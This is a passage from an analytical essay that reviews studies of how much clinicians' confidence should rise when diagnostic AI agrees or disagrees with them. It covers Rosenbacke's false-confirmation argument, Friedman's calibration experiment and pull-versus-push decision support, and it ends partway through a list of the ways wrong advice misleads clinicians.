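In *AI and XAI second opinion*, Rikard Rosenbacke and three colleagues argue that false confirmation, or agreement on a wrong diagnosis, is common and that clinicians rarely notice it. They therefore reject Kempt and Nagel's rule that agreement settles the diagnosis. The version in Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), estimates how often false confirmation occurs by multiplying the clinician's error rate by the tool's. If the clinician is right 70% of the time and the tool 80%, this gives 6% of all cases, the same figure as in the first calculation above.

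That method assumes independent errors. With the easy and hard halves, the figure was 10.5%, so the problem may be more common than Rosenbacke and his colleagues estimate. But they are mistaken that false confirmations reduce diagnostic accuracy, because the clinician already had the wrong diagnosis before the tool agreed with it. The harm comes through her confidence, as in the colitis case.

Data from Rosenbacke's own experiment can be used to check how much an AI's agreement should raise a physician's confidence. Eleven physicians judged which of ten children would have recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with an explanation of the prediction. The AI was right for six of the children, but the physicians were not told this. On their own, the physicians were right in 55 of 110 judgments. Those initial judgments were right in 35 of 59 cases (59%) where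 the AI agreed and in 20 of 51 (39%) where it disagreed. These rates almost exactly match the 60% and 40% that the simple calculation predicts if the physicians' errors are independent of the AI's.

This result is rough because it rests on ten children. The overlap also varied greatly between them. Of the 24 shared errors, nine concerned one child and only two concerned another.

None of the physicians changed a diagnosis when they learned that the AI agreed with it. Rosenbacke attributes this to confirmation bias, but there were only two possible answers and the diagnosis had a 59% chance of being right, so keeping it was the better choice. After seeing the explanations, one physician changed two diagnoses that the AI had supported, making one right and the other wrong. *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, a 2026 bachelor's thesis by Victor Rosenbacke, examined 4,905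 decisions by dermatologists and likewise found that they seldom revised a diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, but calibrated clinicians would do the same.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell only because they gave up six correct diagnoses. They were right in 20 of those 44 judgments before seeing the prediction and in 14 afterward. Rosenbacke also blames false confirmation for most of the fall, but the false confirmations, which make up 24 of the 30 final errors, were mistakes the physicians had already made before they saw the AI's answer.

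The physicians' remarks are better evidence that some of them overvalued agreement with the AI. One said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning", taking the AI's agreement as proof. Another thought that if the AI shared a hypothesis, "then maybe it's more accurate". Rosenbacke sees this as a way for false confirmation to arise, but the inference is correct. Asking physicians to rate their confidence before and after seeing the prediction would show how many reasoned in each way.

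Rosenbacke's objection to Kempt and Nagel still holds after these corrections, because agreement on a hard case may justify only 57% confidence. Rosenbacke and his colleagues would let the physician decide when to consult another human, depending on the uncertainty, the stakes and the patient's wishes. This fits the calculation better than seeking a second human opinion for everyone or never seeking one after agreement.

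They also propose reminding physicians to verify that the AI relied on the same clinical factors as they did and gave them similar weight, but this could backfire. A mismatch might reveal that the AI reached the right answer for a bad reason. But the two would also match if both had made the same mistake, so a match should not reassure the physician much. It would be more useful to ask which findings neither of them had considered.

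### Why confidence may rise too far

Psychology offers several reasons why clinicians might become surer than agreement warrants. They predict different patterns, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to fix on an early impression and adjust it too little. Columbia University's *Cognitive biases* describes a patient who first mentions abdominal pain, which leads the physician to think of the gut. At the end, the patient mentions claudication (leg pain on walking), which suggests an aneurysm, but the physician discounts it. A clinician anchored on her own diagnosis should adjust her confidence too little whether a suggestion agrees or disagrees with her. Anchoring therefore predicts that confidence will stay too high after disagreement, but not that it will rise too far after agreement.

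A clinician who sees the tool's diagnosis first can anchor on it. She will then agree with the tool more often, but each agreement will be weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because her judgment is no longer independent. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. If they also state as much confidence as they would after reaching the same diagnosis independently, anchoring makes them overconfident.

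A clinician may also *search selectively*, looking for findings that fit the diagnosis and stopping when she has enough. AHRQ PSNet, the US agency's patient safety site, names two main cognitive sources of diagnostic error: seeking only enough information for a first impression, and keeping that impression as new information arrives. After the tool agreed, the colitis doctor might reread the chart, notice the cramps and the history of colitis, and feel surer still, even though she had already used both to reach 70%. If selective search is the cause, the excess confidence should be largest when a clinician can return to a chart full of ambiguous findings, and absent when she has only the tool's answer.

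*Fluent explanations* could raise confidence because people tend to believe what is easy to follow. If so, a well-written explanation should raise confidence more than a diagnosis alone, even when it adds no new finding, and should do so equally for right and wrong suggestions. Clinicians have reason to be persuaded if the tool explains its right answers better than its wrong ones, but language models can write fluently about both. Experiments that vary the explanation while keeping the diagnosis fixed can test whether clinicians notice which explanations are better.

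Finally, a clinician may *count the tool twice*. In the first example, the tool is right for 24 of the 38 patients on whom it disagrees with the clinician, so if she adopts its answer she should be 63% sure. If she then treats their new agreement as further support, she multiplies her odds by 4 a second time and becomes 87% sure, although she has learned nothing new. Clinicians who do this should be overconfident in the diagnoses they took from the tool, but not in those they had reached themselves.

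### How physicians monitor themselves and the tool

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens between a suggestion and a final diagnosis. In the study, 47 medical students and newly practising doctors thought aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Each participant judged one patient without advice, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice. The advice, "COPD" or "NO COPD", appeared beside a CT scan and a table of lung measurements. The scan and measurements always pointed to the correct answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves but presented it as coming from an AI with 90% accuracy.

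Participants were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 usable trials with wrong advice, participants initially favoured the right diagnosis in 36 but finally chose it in only 24.

Jussupow and colleagues distinguish *self-monitoring*, judging how well one is reasoning, from *system-monitoring*, judging how well the system is doing. When the AI's advice contradicted them, some participants only compared how much they trusted themselves with how much they trusted the AI. One had recognised COPD from the scan and measurements. She then decided that she was no expert and the tool was probably accurate, and answered "NO COPD" without looking at the data again.

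Others did return to the data, but many checked only one side. Some reread the findings behind their own diagnosis without considering that the AI might be right, while others looked for findings that would support the AI. One participant who had noted several signs of COPD decided that the patient might have only emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD, because this allowed him to accept the AI's "NO COPD". Participants who examined both their own reasoning and the AI's usually reached the right diagnosis.

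When the advice agreed with them, participants checked much less. Some had read the scan and the measurements before noticing that the AI agreed. Others started from the advice and interpreted the scan in light of it, and one of these said afterwards, "At least it gave me a lot of certainty." Such a participant has the AI's judgment but no separate one of her own. In the example with accuracies of 70% and 80%, she would be entitled to 80% confidence. If she adopted the 90% that independent agreement justifies, she would be counting the AI's judgment twice, in a way that is easy to miss.

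By contrast, participants who knowingly gave up their own diagnosis for the AI's reported the lowest confidence of any group, averaging 1.81, compared with 3.47 for those who had read the data first and found that the AI agreed. Half of those who switched would have liked to ask a human expert. So people may count the AI's opinion twice mainly when they do not realise that their own opinion came from it.

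High confidence did not always reflect careful checking either. Some participants rejected the advice after finding what they took to be the cause of the AI's mistake, such as one odd measurement or a badly rendered image, though the researchers had built in no such fault. These participants' confidence averaged 3.34, about the same as the 3.30 of those who had weighed both sides. They were right to reject the advice only because it happened to be wrong, and the same habit would have led them to dismiss good advice.

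Because the AI was labelled 90% accurate, the participants' confidence is hard to call unreasonable. Someone who is right 77% of the time and believes that a tool is right 90% of the time should be 97% sure of her answer if the tool independently agrees, and only 27% sure if it disagrees. It was therefore sensible for anyone who could not settle the matter from the scan to side with the AI. In fact the advice was wrong half the time, so its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. False information about the tool is enough to explain this kind of overconfidence, without any of the psychological accounts.

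Jussupow and colleagues asked for confidence only once per case, after the advice, so they could not measure how much it rose. They also used the questionnaire answers in sorting participants into groups, so some of the differences in confidence between groups may reflect the sorting. Still, participants were less confident when the AI had contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong, which is the direction the calculation requires.

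In a further experiment, 21 students and new doctors saw the advice only after the scan and the measurements. Fewer of them built their diagnosis on the advice, but more ignored it when it conflicted with their own view. Twelve experienced radiologists never started from the advice, and they often ignored it even when it was correct. They were right in 10 of 12 cases with correct advice, the same as with no advice, and in 8 of 12 with wrong advice. Eight of the twelve radiologists had seen the advice last, so experience may not explain how they used it. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice keeps their judgment separate from the tool's and makes agreement more informative, but it may make them slower to give up a wrong diagnosis when the tool suggests a different one.

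## Whether clinicians know when they need help

A pull tool can correct a misdiagnosis only if the clinician decides to consult it, so its value depends on whether clinicians feel unsure about the cases they get wrong. Researchers can study this without a tool by measuring how well low confidence predicts misdiagnosis.

### Friedman's experiment

In the most direct test, *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (2005), Charles Friedman, Gatti and colleagues recruited 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty physicians at three academic medical centres. They wrote detailed synopses of 36 difficult internal medicine cases and divided them into four sets of nine. Each participant listed possible diagnoses for every case in one set. A list counted as right if it included the true diagnosis. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the synopses often left out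 the biopsy or scan that would have led straight to the answer.

The study measured confidence indirectly. Participants rated from 1 to 4 whether they would ask for further help with the case, and the researchers treated little wish for help as high confidence. This is a poor measure of calibration, partly because a physician who is fairly sure of a diagnosis may still want a second opinion if the treatment is dangerous. But it is close to the right question for judging pull tools, which physicians must choose to consult. Its main weakness there is that saying one would ask is easier than asking in a busy clinic, which takes time, so the answers probably overstate how often these physicians would consult anything in practice.

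Residents were right in 44% of cases and faculty in 50%. The researchers called a case "aligned" if the participant was sure and right, or unsure and wrong. Residents were aligned in 63% of cases and faculty in 64%, so faculty were more accurate but barely better at knowing which of their diagnoses were right. Students were aligned most often, in 78% of cases. Friedman attributed this to their knowing that the cases were far beyond them. The overall accuracy of 40% implies that students were right about 26% of the time, so a student who said they were unsure in every case would have been aligned in about 74%.

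When residents' confidence did not match their correctness, they were overconfident in 41% of cases and underconfident in 59%. For faculty, the shares were roughly 35% and 64%. The breakdown below combines these shares with the accuracy figures.

| Per 100 cases | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong but sure | Wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Residents** | 22 | 22 | 15 | 41 |
| **Faculty** | 27 | 23 | 13 | 37 |

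Suppose the faculty physicians had a pull tool and consulted it whenever they were unsure. They would open it in 60 of every 100 cases, and those 60 would include 37 of their 50 errors, or 74%. Sixty cases chosen at random would include 60% of their errors on average. Residents would open the tool in 63 of every 100 cases and include 73% of their errors, compared with 63% at random. Confidence is therefore a better guide than chance to when to ask, but only by 10 to 14 percentage points. Physicians would still not consult the tool for 13 errors in every 100 faculty cases and 15 in every 100 resident cases.

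The "right but unsure" column is probably too large. A physician counted as right if the true disease was anywhere on her list, even fourth behind three wrong ones. If she then wanted help, she counted as underconfident, though wanting help was sensible. She also had good reason to hesitate when the decisive test result was missing. The same scoring rule probably makes the "wrong but sure" column too small, because it leaves out physicians who were sure of a wrong leading diagnosis but listed the true one further down. The errors that remain in that column are serious, because the physician had not thought of the disease at all and saw little need for help.

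Friedman's group had presented an earlier analysis of the experiment at a conference in 2001, and its results do not fully agree with those of the later analysis. The 2001 analysis used the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.12 for students, 0.10 for faculty and 0.04 for residents, and the residents' figure was not statistically significant. Participants were overconfident in 17% of all cases and underconfident more often.

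In both analyses, underconfidence was more common than overconfidence. But the 2005 percentages imply much stronger correlations, about 0.29 for faculty and 0.24 for residents. The earlier overconfidence rate of 17% is also inconsistent with the later figures. If faculty were overconfident in 13% of cases and residents in 15%, students would have to have been overconfident in 23%, but they were misaligned in only 22%. The group must have measured confidence differently in the two analyses, or drawn the line between sure and unsure in a different place. In the 2001 account, participants rated their confidence in each diagnosis on the list, whereas the 2005 ratings were about help with the case as a whole. That might explain the gap, since a resident can have little idea which of her five candidate diseases is right and still know that the case is too hard for her. A pull tool depends only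 on clinicians knowing when a case is too hard, so the 2005 figures are the better guide. The missing association among residents in 2001 is weak evidence that residents can't tell when they need help.

### Easy and hard cases

A tool can help most with difficult cases, so it matters whether clinicians recognize them. In 2013 Meyer and Singh tested this by asking 118 general internists from an online physician community to diagnose four vignettes each, two easier and two harder. The internists received information in stages, starting with the history and physical examination, then general test results, and finally the definitive test. After each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

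The clinicians were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. In *Bold and Wrong*, an interview about the study, Meyer says that "pretty much everyone is getting it wrong" on the really difficult cases while still rating their confidence at around six.

The internists rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases, where they were right about 55% of the time, and at 6.4 on the harder ones, where they were right about 6% of the time. If these ratings are read as 72% and 64%, the internists were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and by 58 on the harder ones. Ratings don't convert exactly into probabilities, but a 6.4 is hard to reconcile with a 6% success rate under any conversion.

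For a pull system, how much a physician's confidence drops on hard cases matters more than how high it is overall. A physician who is always too sure can compensate by consulting the tool more readily, say whenever her confidence is below 9. But between the easier and the hard cases, accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points and confidence by less than one point, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of case well. Suppose an internist's ratings vary around the two confidence averages with a standard deviation of 2 points. If she consults the tool whenever her rating is below 6.8, halfway between the averages, she will consult it for 58% of the hard cases and 42% of the easier ones. To catch 90% of the hard cases, she would have to set the threshold at about 9, but then she would also consult the tool for 81% of the easier ones and might as well leave it on for every case.

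Before they saw the definitive results, the internists also listed what else they wanted for each case, such as more tests, a second opinion, an informal word with a colleague, a referral or reference materials. Those who were more confident asked for fewer tests, so misplaced confidence did affect what they planned to do. The best argument for pull in this study is that internists asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, even though their confidence had barely changed. A diagnostic program is more like a reference book than a scan. Perhaps some internists recognised that a case was unfamiliar and wanted to read up on it, without becoming much less confident in their leading diagnosis. If so, confidence ratings understate how well physicians can tell when to open a tool.

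Specialists show a similar pattern in their own field. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 42% of 132 case assessments. Rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% on average when the right diagnosis was among their three, and at 55% when it was not. Even the lower estimate is well above 42%, and a six-point difference is little help in deciding which cases to look up. Looking cases up could have helped, since Ada, the symptom checker in the comparison, put the right diagnosis first in 54% of cases, compared with 32% for the physicians.

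One explanation for such small differences is that confidence and accuracy have partly separate causes. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared clinicians' confidence with their accuracy. It concludes that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one of the studies, clinicians grew more confident when they received extra facts about the patient that had no diagnostic value. A long patient record might therefore make clinicians more confident about a hard case without helping them diagnose it.

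It is unclear whether experience improves clinicians' calibration. Aiyer and colleagues cite some studies in which calibration did not improve with seniority, and others in which experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowered their confidence when they saw one. A pull tool relies on clinicians recognising such cases, because they must choose to consult it. In some experiments, feedback during training and explicit instructions to consider alternative diagnoses improved calibration, but simply telling clinicians to reflect on their decision did not improve it.

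### How much hard cases exaggerate

Friedman deliberately chose difficult cases, and almost half the internists misdiagnosed even Meyer's "easier" vignettes. Researchers who choose cases that most doctors get wrong will nearly always find overconfidence, because doctors base their sense of how often they are right on their experience with ordinary patients.

A hypothetical doctor is 70% confident in every diagnosis. Of her next 100 patients, five are as hard to diagnose as Meyer's hard vignettes. She is right for 6% of patients like that and 73% of the others, which makes her right about 70% of the time and well calibrated overall. A researcher who tested her only on the hard cases would report that she was overconfident by 64 percentage points.

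This is a good reason not to quote the 58-point gap as a fact about everyday medicine. It is a much weaker argument for pull, because the doctor in the example still doesn't know which five patients she should look up.

Using written cases may also distort the result, and more than half the studies in Aiyer and colleagues' review did so. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which nurses were less accurate in a realistic simulation than on paper but also less confident, so their confidence reflected at least some of the drop in accuracy. Doctors in a clinic can also go back to the patient, wait for a blood result or see how a treatment works, any of which may show them that a diagnosis may be wrong.

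The findings on overconfidence are also less uniform than the best-known experiments suggest. Some of the reviewed studies found underconfidence, which was common among trainees. The relationship between confidence and seeking help varies too. Less confident hospital doctors in the US ordered more tests, and better calibrated pathologists were more likely to ask for further tests when they were unsure, which is how a pull system is supposed to work. But in another study, more confident clinicians referred more patients to specialists.

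### Simulated consultations and hospital notes

Two newer sources come closer to practice than a written case does. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients and drafts a diagnosis and plan for a physician to approve. For comparison, a group of 20 primary care physicians and a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants did the same job without AI, interviewing actors by text message across 60 scenarios and writing up each case. They rated their confidence in their diagnostic assessment and in their plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the section was complete and accurate. Other physicians then rated how complete the same sections were.

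The primary care physicians were more confident than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but the independent raters did not find the physicians' work more complete. The physicians' confidence also did not predict which of their notes the raters would find complete. The confidence ratings of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants followed the independent ratings more closely.

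The comparison doesn't quite support Vedadi and colleagues' claim that the physicians were overconfident, because a physician's 4 for "complete and accurate" and a rater's 4 for completeness are different people's answers to different questions. The lack of a relation between the two sets of ratings is stronger evidence, since it depends only on how each set orders the notes. It is also a bigger problem for pull support, which clinicians have to request themselves. If these physicians had been able to request a tool for the notes they felt least sure of, they would not have been choosing their weakest notes.

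The study doesn't establish that nurse practitioners know their limits better than doctors do. The physicians were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years in practice, compared with 8 for the nurse practitioners and 6 for the physician assistants. All the clinicians were also told not to give the patient a diagnosis during the interview. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that this was harder for the physicians, who learn to test diagnoses as they ask questions.

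The other source, *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, covers 850 admission records of real patients at the Royal London Hospital in March 2019, written by 71 doctors below consultant grade. The doctor gave a single working diagnosis in 420 records and expressed no doubt about it in 309 of them (74%). The other 430 records contained several diagnoses, and 80% of these records included some expression of uncertainty.

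Some of the single diagnoses needed no qualification because the doctor had only restated a symptom or sign, such as chest pain (67 cases), or named an abnormal laboratory result (16 cases). Even if all 83 were among the 309 unqualified diagnoses, doctors still named a specific disease without qualification in 226 of 337 records (67%).

This does not establish overconfidence, because the researchers could not link the working diagnoses to the final ones, so nobody knows how many of the unqualified ones were wrong. Many of the cases may have been straightforward. Doctors may also choose their words for reasons other than expressing belief. In the UK, the hospital staff who code diagnoses for official records can accept "probable" but not "likely" or "query", so a doctor who knows the rule has a reason to avoid those two words.

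A hospital that wanted software to offer help whenever a doctor was unsure could not identify those cases from the notes. The researchers suggest adding a box beneath the working diagnosis where doctors would rate their certainty from 1 to 10, and patients they consulted thought that low ratings could help to identify difficult cases. Software could act on these ratings, but they would be only as reliable as doctors' judgment of themselves. A doctor who was sure of a wrong diagnosis would enter a high rating and get no help.

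### Pull, push or both

Friedman's group concluded in 2001 that decision support needs to offer advice unprompted as well as on request, because clinicians will often be wrong about what they need to know. In the 2005 interview, Friedman also thought that always waiting for physicians to ask was probably "suboptimal".

This is a sound argument against relying on pull alone. In 13 to 15 of every 100 cases, the physician was wrong and saw no need to ask for help, and the true figure is probably higher. Underconfidence adds a second problem. In 23 of the 60 cases in which faculty would have consulted a tool, they already had the right diagnosis on their list. Pull therefore exposes physicians who are right but unsure to a tool's mistakes, and they are the most likely to defer to it.

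The experiment is a weaker argument that pushing suggestions to physicians would do better, because it shows that some are wrong and sure but not that they would listen. The 2005 paper warns that they may be unreceptive to evidence against their view. The tool also has to suggest the right diagnosis. AHRQ's *friedman cp et al 1999* summarises a trial of two diagnostic programs in which participants listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before consulting the program and 45.4% afterwards, a net gain of 115 out of the roughly 1,170 cases that had been wrong. At that rate, pushing suggestions to the physicians who made the 13 confident errors would have corrected one or two of them, even if those physicians were as open to advice as everyone else. Better programs would correct more, but not many more if confident physicians don't read the suggestions.

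Push also interrupts physicians who don't need help, and how often it does so depends heavily on the mix of cases. Faculty were sure in 40 of every 100 cases and wrong in 13 of those 40, so about one in three interruptions would have reached a physician who needed it. In an ordinary clinic, a doctor might be sure about 90 patients in 100 and wrong about four of them. She would then get more than 20 interruptions for each one she needed, and would soon learn to dismiss them. Hard laboratory cases therefore make push look more useful than it would be in an ordinary clinic, for the same reason that they exaggerate overconfidence.

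How well a clinician judges her own ability may affect how much she gains from a tool, as well as whether she opens it. Martin's data on radiologists suggest that calibration predicts who benefits from AI. If so, tools that clinicians must choose to open would help those who already know their limits more than those who don't.

A compromise is to have the tool run in the background and interrupt only when its diagnosis differs from the clinician's recorded diagnosis. In the earlier two-disease example with independent errors, the tool would interrupt the clinician for 38 patients in 100, and she would have misdiagnosed 24 of those. This would probably catch far more errors per consultation than if she consulted the tool only when she felt unsure. But the tool gives no warning when it makes the same error as the clinician, so it would not have alerted the colitis doctor.

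## Experiments with written cases and prepared suggestions

A tool that suggests the same wrong diagnosis a clinician has already made may make the clinician more confident in it. This is hard to study in a clinic because nobody knows at the time which suggestions are wrong. But researchers who use written cases can include a wrong suggestion on purpose. Several such experiments recorded only whether clinicians accepted the suggestion, while a few also recorded how confident they said they were.

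### Confidence with right, wrong and no advice

In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues asked medical interns in Rotterdam to diagnose six invented patients from referral letters. Each intern read two letters that gave only the main complaint, two in which the general practitioner (GP) suggested the right diagnosis, and two in which the GP suggested a plausible wrong one. For a patient with a twisted ovary, for example, the wrong suggestion was appendicitis. After each letter, the interns named the most likely diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Forty-four interns finished, but the researchers excluded five for answering implausibly fast, leaving 39.

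Confidence averaged 6.23 with no suggestion, 6.21 with a correct one and 6.36 with an incorrect one. With so few interns, these figures don't rule out a true rise of half a point after incorrect suggestions, but they make a large rise unlikely.

The wrong suggestions hardly misled the interns, though. They were fully right in 47% of cases with no suggestion, 59% with a right one and 56% with a wrong one. The experiment therefore can't show how sure clinicians are after a suggestion has misled them. In one case, a painful leg due to the skin infection erysipelas, 11 of 15 interns were right when the GP wrongly suggested a blood clot, compared with 4 of 13 when the GP suggested nothing. Perhaps the suggestion made them look for signs of a clot and notice that these were missing. With groups this small, the difference may also be due to chance.

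The suggestions did reduce the number of alternatives the interns considered. When later asked for other possible diagnoses, interns listed an average of 1.85 for letters without a suggestion, 1.52 for those with a correct one and 1.42 for those with a wrong one. So a suggestion can narrow clinicians' thinking without increasing their confidence, which confidence ratings alone would not show. The ratings also differed little between right and wrong diagnoses, averaging 6.51 and 6.00 respectively.

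The experiment shows that a diagnosis attached to a case need not raise the reader's confidence, but it doesn't show that software would have the same effect, because the advice came from a doctor. The interns may have considered a GP more or less reliable than a program. A GP has also met the patient, so her opinion may reflect something the letter leaves out, while a program would have only the letter. And a diagnosis in a referral question is partly a request to check it, which may make the reader more cautious about accepting it.

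Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that reads a child's medical notes, underlines sentences that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, and suggests whether the child meets them. Twenty-one clinicians, ten of whom had not finished their medical training, each read the real notes of four children, two with the program's help and two without. They decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation and rated their confidence as "not confident", "confident" or "very confident", which the researchers coded as 0, 1 and 2. The researchers included two children about whom the program was wrong, and did not tell the clinicians which suggestions were right.

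| | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staal and colleagues: confidence (0–10)** | 6.23 | 6.21 | 6.36 |
| **Staal and colleagues: share right** | 47% | 59% | 56% |
| **Leroy and colleagues: confidence (0–2)** | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| **Leroy and colleagues: share right** | 66.7% | 62.5% | 40.0% |

In the autism study, clinicians were less accurate when the program was wrong, but no less confident. If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because no one could tell from clinicians' confidence that the program had misled them. But only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so confidence could really be about 0.3 points lower after wrong suggestions than after right ones, or 0.5 points higher.

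The comparison also mixes the effect of wrong advice with differences between the children. The program was wrong about only two children, and clinicians might have found those two hard anyway. For one of the two, half of the decisions without the program were wrong, even though the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that the child had autism. It would be fairer to compare clinicians' confidence about the same two children with and without the program.

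Average confidence over all decisions was 1.09 without the program and 1.33 with it. Leroy and colleagues call this rise significant at *p* = .058 in their discussion, although the usual threshold is .05 and they call it a strong trend in their results section. They also treated the 84 decisions as independent in their test, although each clinician made four, which could have made the *p*-value too high or too low.

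Nearly all of the rise came from clinicians still in training. Their confidence rose from 0.70 to 1.15, while fully trained clinicians' confidence rose from 1.45 to 1.50. Trainees' accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Neither this fall nor the difference between the two groups' rises in confidence was statistically significant. Trainees made four decisions when the program was wrong, and all four were wrong. The average and spread of their ratings imply that they were "confident" in three of these decisions and "very confident" in one. These four ratings are the study's only direct measure of how sure clinicians were after following wrong advice.

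Clinicians may notice that a suggestion is dubious and follow it anyway. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sensible or deliberately wrong. The residents rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Junior residents' median rating was 4 for sensible estimates and 3 for wrong ones, so they had some sense of which were wrong. Yet they recommended the right next step for 77% of patients when the estimates were sensible and only 45% when they were wrong. Senior residents' median ratings were 5 and 1, and their accuracy barely changed. These ratings measure trust in the AI estimates, not the residents' confidence in their own diagnoses.

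### Confidence after a search

Clinicians who look something up choose what to read, and they may find support for a wrong answer even if nobody planted it. In *The Impact of an Online Evidence System on Confidence in Decision Making* (Westbrook, Gosling and Coiera, 2005), 44 doctors and 31 senior nurses answered questions about eight clinical scenarios before and after searching a collection of online evidence. The researchers knew the right answers but did not control what the participants found. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* reports that one question was whether the evidence supports putting drainage tubes in the eardrums of a child with normal hearing (it does not). This question is about treatment, so the results apply to diagnosis only by analogy.

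Before searching, doctors answered 37% of the scenarios correctly and nurses 18%. Participants were confident or very confident in 56% of their right answers and 34% of their wrong ones. Doctors were more confident in their wrong answers than nurses were. After searching, both groups answered half of the scenarios correctly.

Participants also rated their confidence in the evidence they had found. Among those who kept a wrong answer after searching, more than half were confident or very confident in that evidence. Comparing this figure with the earlier 34% does not show that searching made people surer of their mistakes, because confidence in evidence is different from confidence in an answer. A doctor can think highly of a clinical trial and still doubt that it applies to her patient. The group also excluded people who had corrected their answers after searching, so those who remained had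 probably found evidence in favour of theirs.

Participants who had not known the answer beforehand were equally confident in the evidence whether it led them to a right or a wrong answer, so their confidence had no discrimination. Perhaps they had no view of their own to test the evidence against, like the participants in the COPD experiment who started from the AI's advice and interpreted the scan in light of it.

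A rise in confidence can also be justified. In *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource*, 59 clinicians answered questions with a local knowledge resource and with other websites. With the local resource, they were more confident, their odds of being right were about six times as high, and misplaced confidence was less frequent. Good enough information can therefore make clinicians both more confident and better calibrated.

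### Shared errors and adopted errors

A wrong suggestion can affect two clinicians differently even if both then give the same wrong diagnosis. One may have already reached that diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, while the other would have diagnosed the case correctly without it. Experiments that didn't measure confidence can still help show how common each situation is.

In *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 24 residents accepted or rejected a suggested diagnosis for each of six written cases. Judging from their scores, they accepted 74% of the right suggestions and 53% of the wrong ones. The colitis example comes from the follow-up, *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, in which 38 other residents accepted 80% of the right suggestions and 52% of the wrong ones. Those who had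 first seen four right suggestions in a row were no more likely to accept the wrong ones that followed.

A pilot for the follow-up gives an idea of how often residents would have made these mistakes unaided. Fifteen residents diagnosed the same cases without suggestions, with the same 75-second limit per case. They were right 82% of the time on the cases later shown with wrong suggestions. At most 18% of their diagnoses therefore matched the wrong suggestion, whereas residents in the experiment accepted it 52% of the time. On these figures, about two thirds of the acceptances came from residents who would otherwise have been right. The estimate is rough, partly because the pilot was small and agreeing with a diagnosis on the page takes less effort than producing one.

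The same group also studied what residents notice after seeing a suggestion. In an experiment that van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2011) presented at a conference, 38 residents judged four suggested diagnoses and then listed the findings they would mention to a supervisor. They reported 39% of the findings that supported the suggested diagnosis and 25% of those that supported the alternative, whether or not the suggestion was right. Selective search would produce this difference, but residents who had just judged a diagnosis would also naturally tell a supervisor about the findings relevant to it. Even residents who rejected the suggestion showed the same pattern, so mentioning a finding did not mean that it had convinced them.

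None of these experiments can show how sure the residents were. In the follow-up paper, the researchers wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested both physicians' accuracy on cases with suggested diagnoses and their confidence in their conclusions.

When wrong advice comes from a real program rather than from researchers, clinicians are more likely to make the same mistake without seeing the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctor could see in only some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in about 56% of consultations where the doctor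 could see it and about 39% where the doctor could not.

If the hidden suggestions are a fair guide, roughly 70% of the doctors who agreed with a visible wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake without it. In the residents' experiment, the equivalent figure was at most about a third. The cases and doctors differed, and in the Spanish study the difference between visible and hidden suggestions was not statistically significant (*p* = .09). Still, the study designs give good reason to expect the two figures to differ. Van den Berge and colleagues attached wrong suggestions to cases that most residents could diagnose. The Spanish assistant received only the doctor's questions and the patient's answers, so a doctor who pursued the wrong disease also steered the assistant towards it.

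Experiments with planted errors may therefore overestimate how often tools lead clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis. They may also miss many cases like that of the colitis doctor, whose diagnosis was already wrong when the tool suggested the same one.

### Three effects of wrong advice

Wrong advice can leave clinicians too sure in three ways:

- *Confirmation*: the clinician already holds the wrong diagnosis, and the tool's agreement makes her surer of it.
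- *Switching*: she gives up a right diagnosis for the tool's wrong one and becomes surer than she was before.
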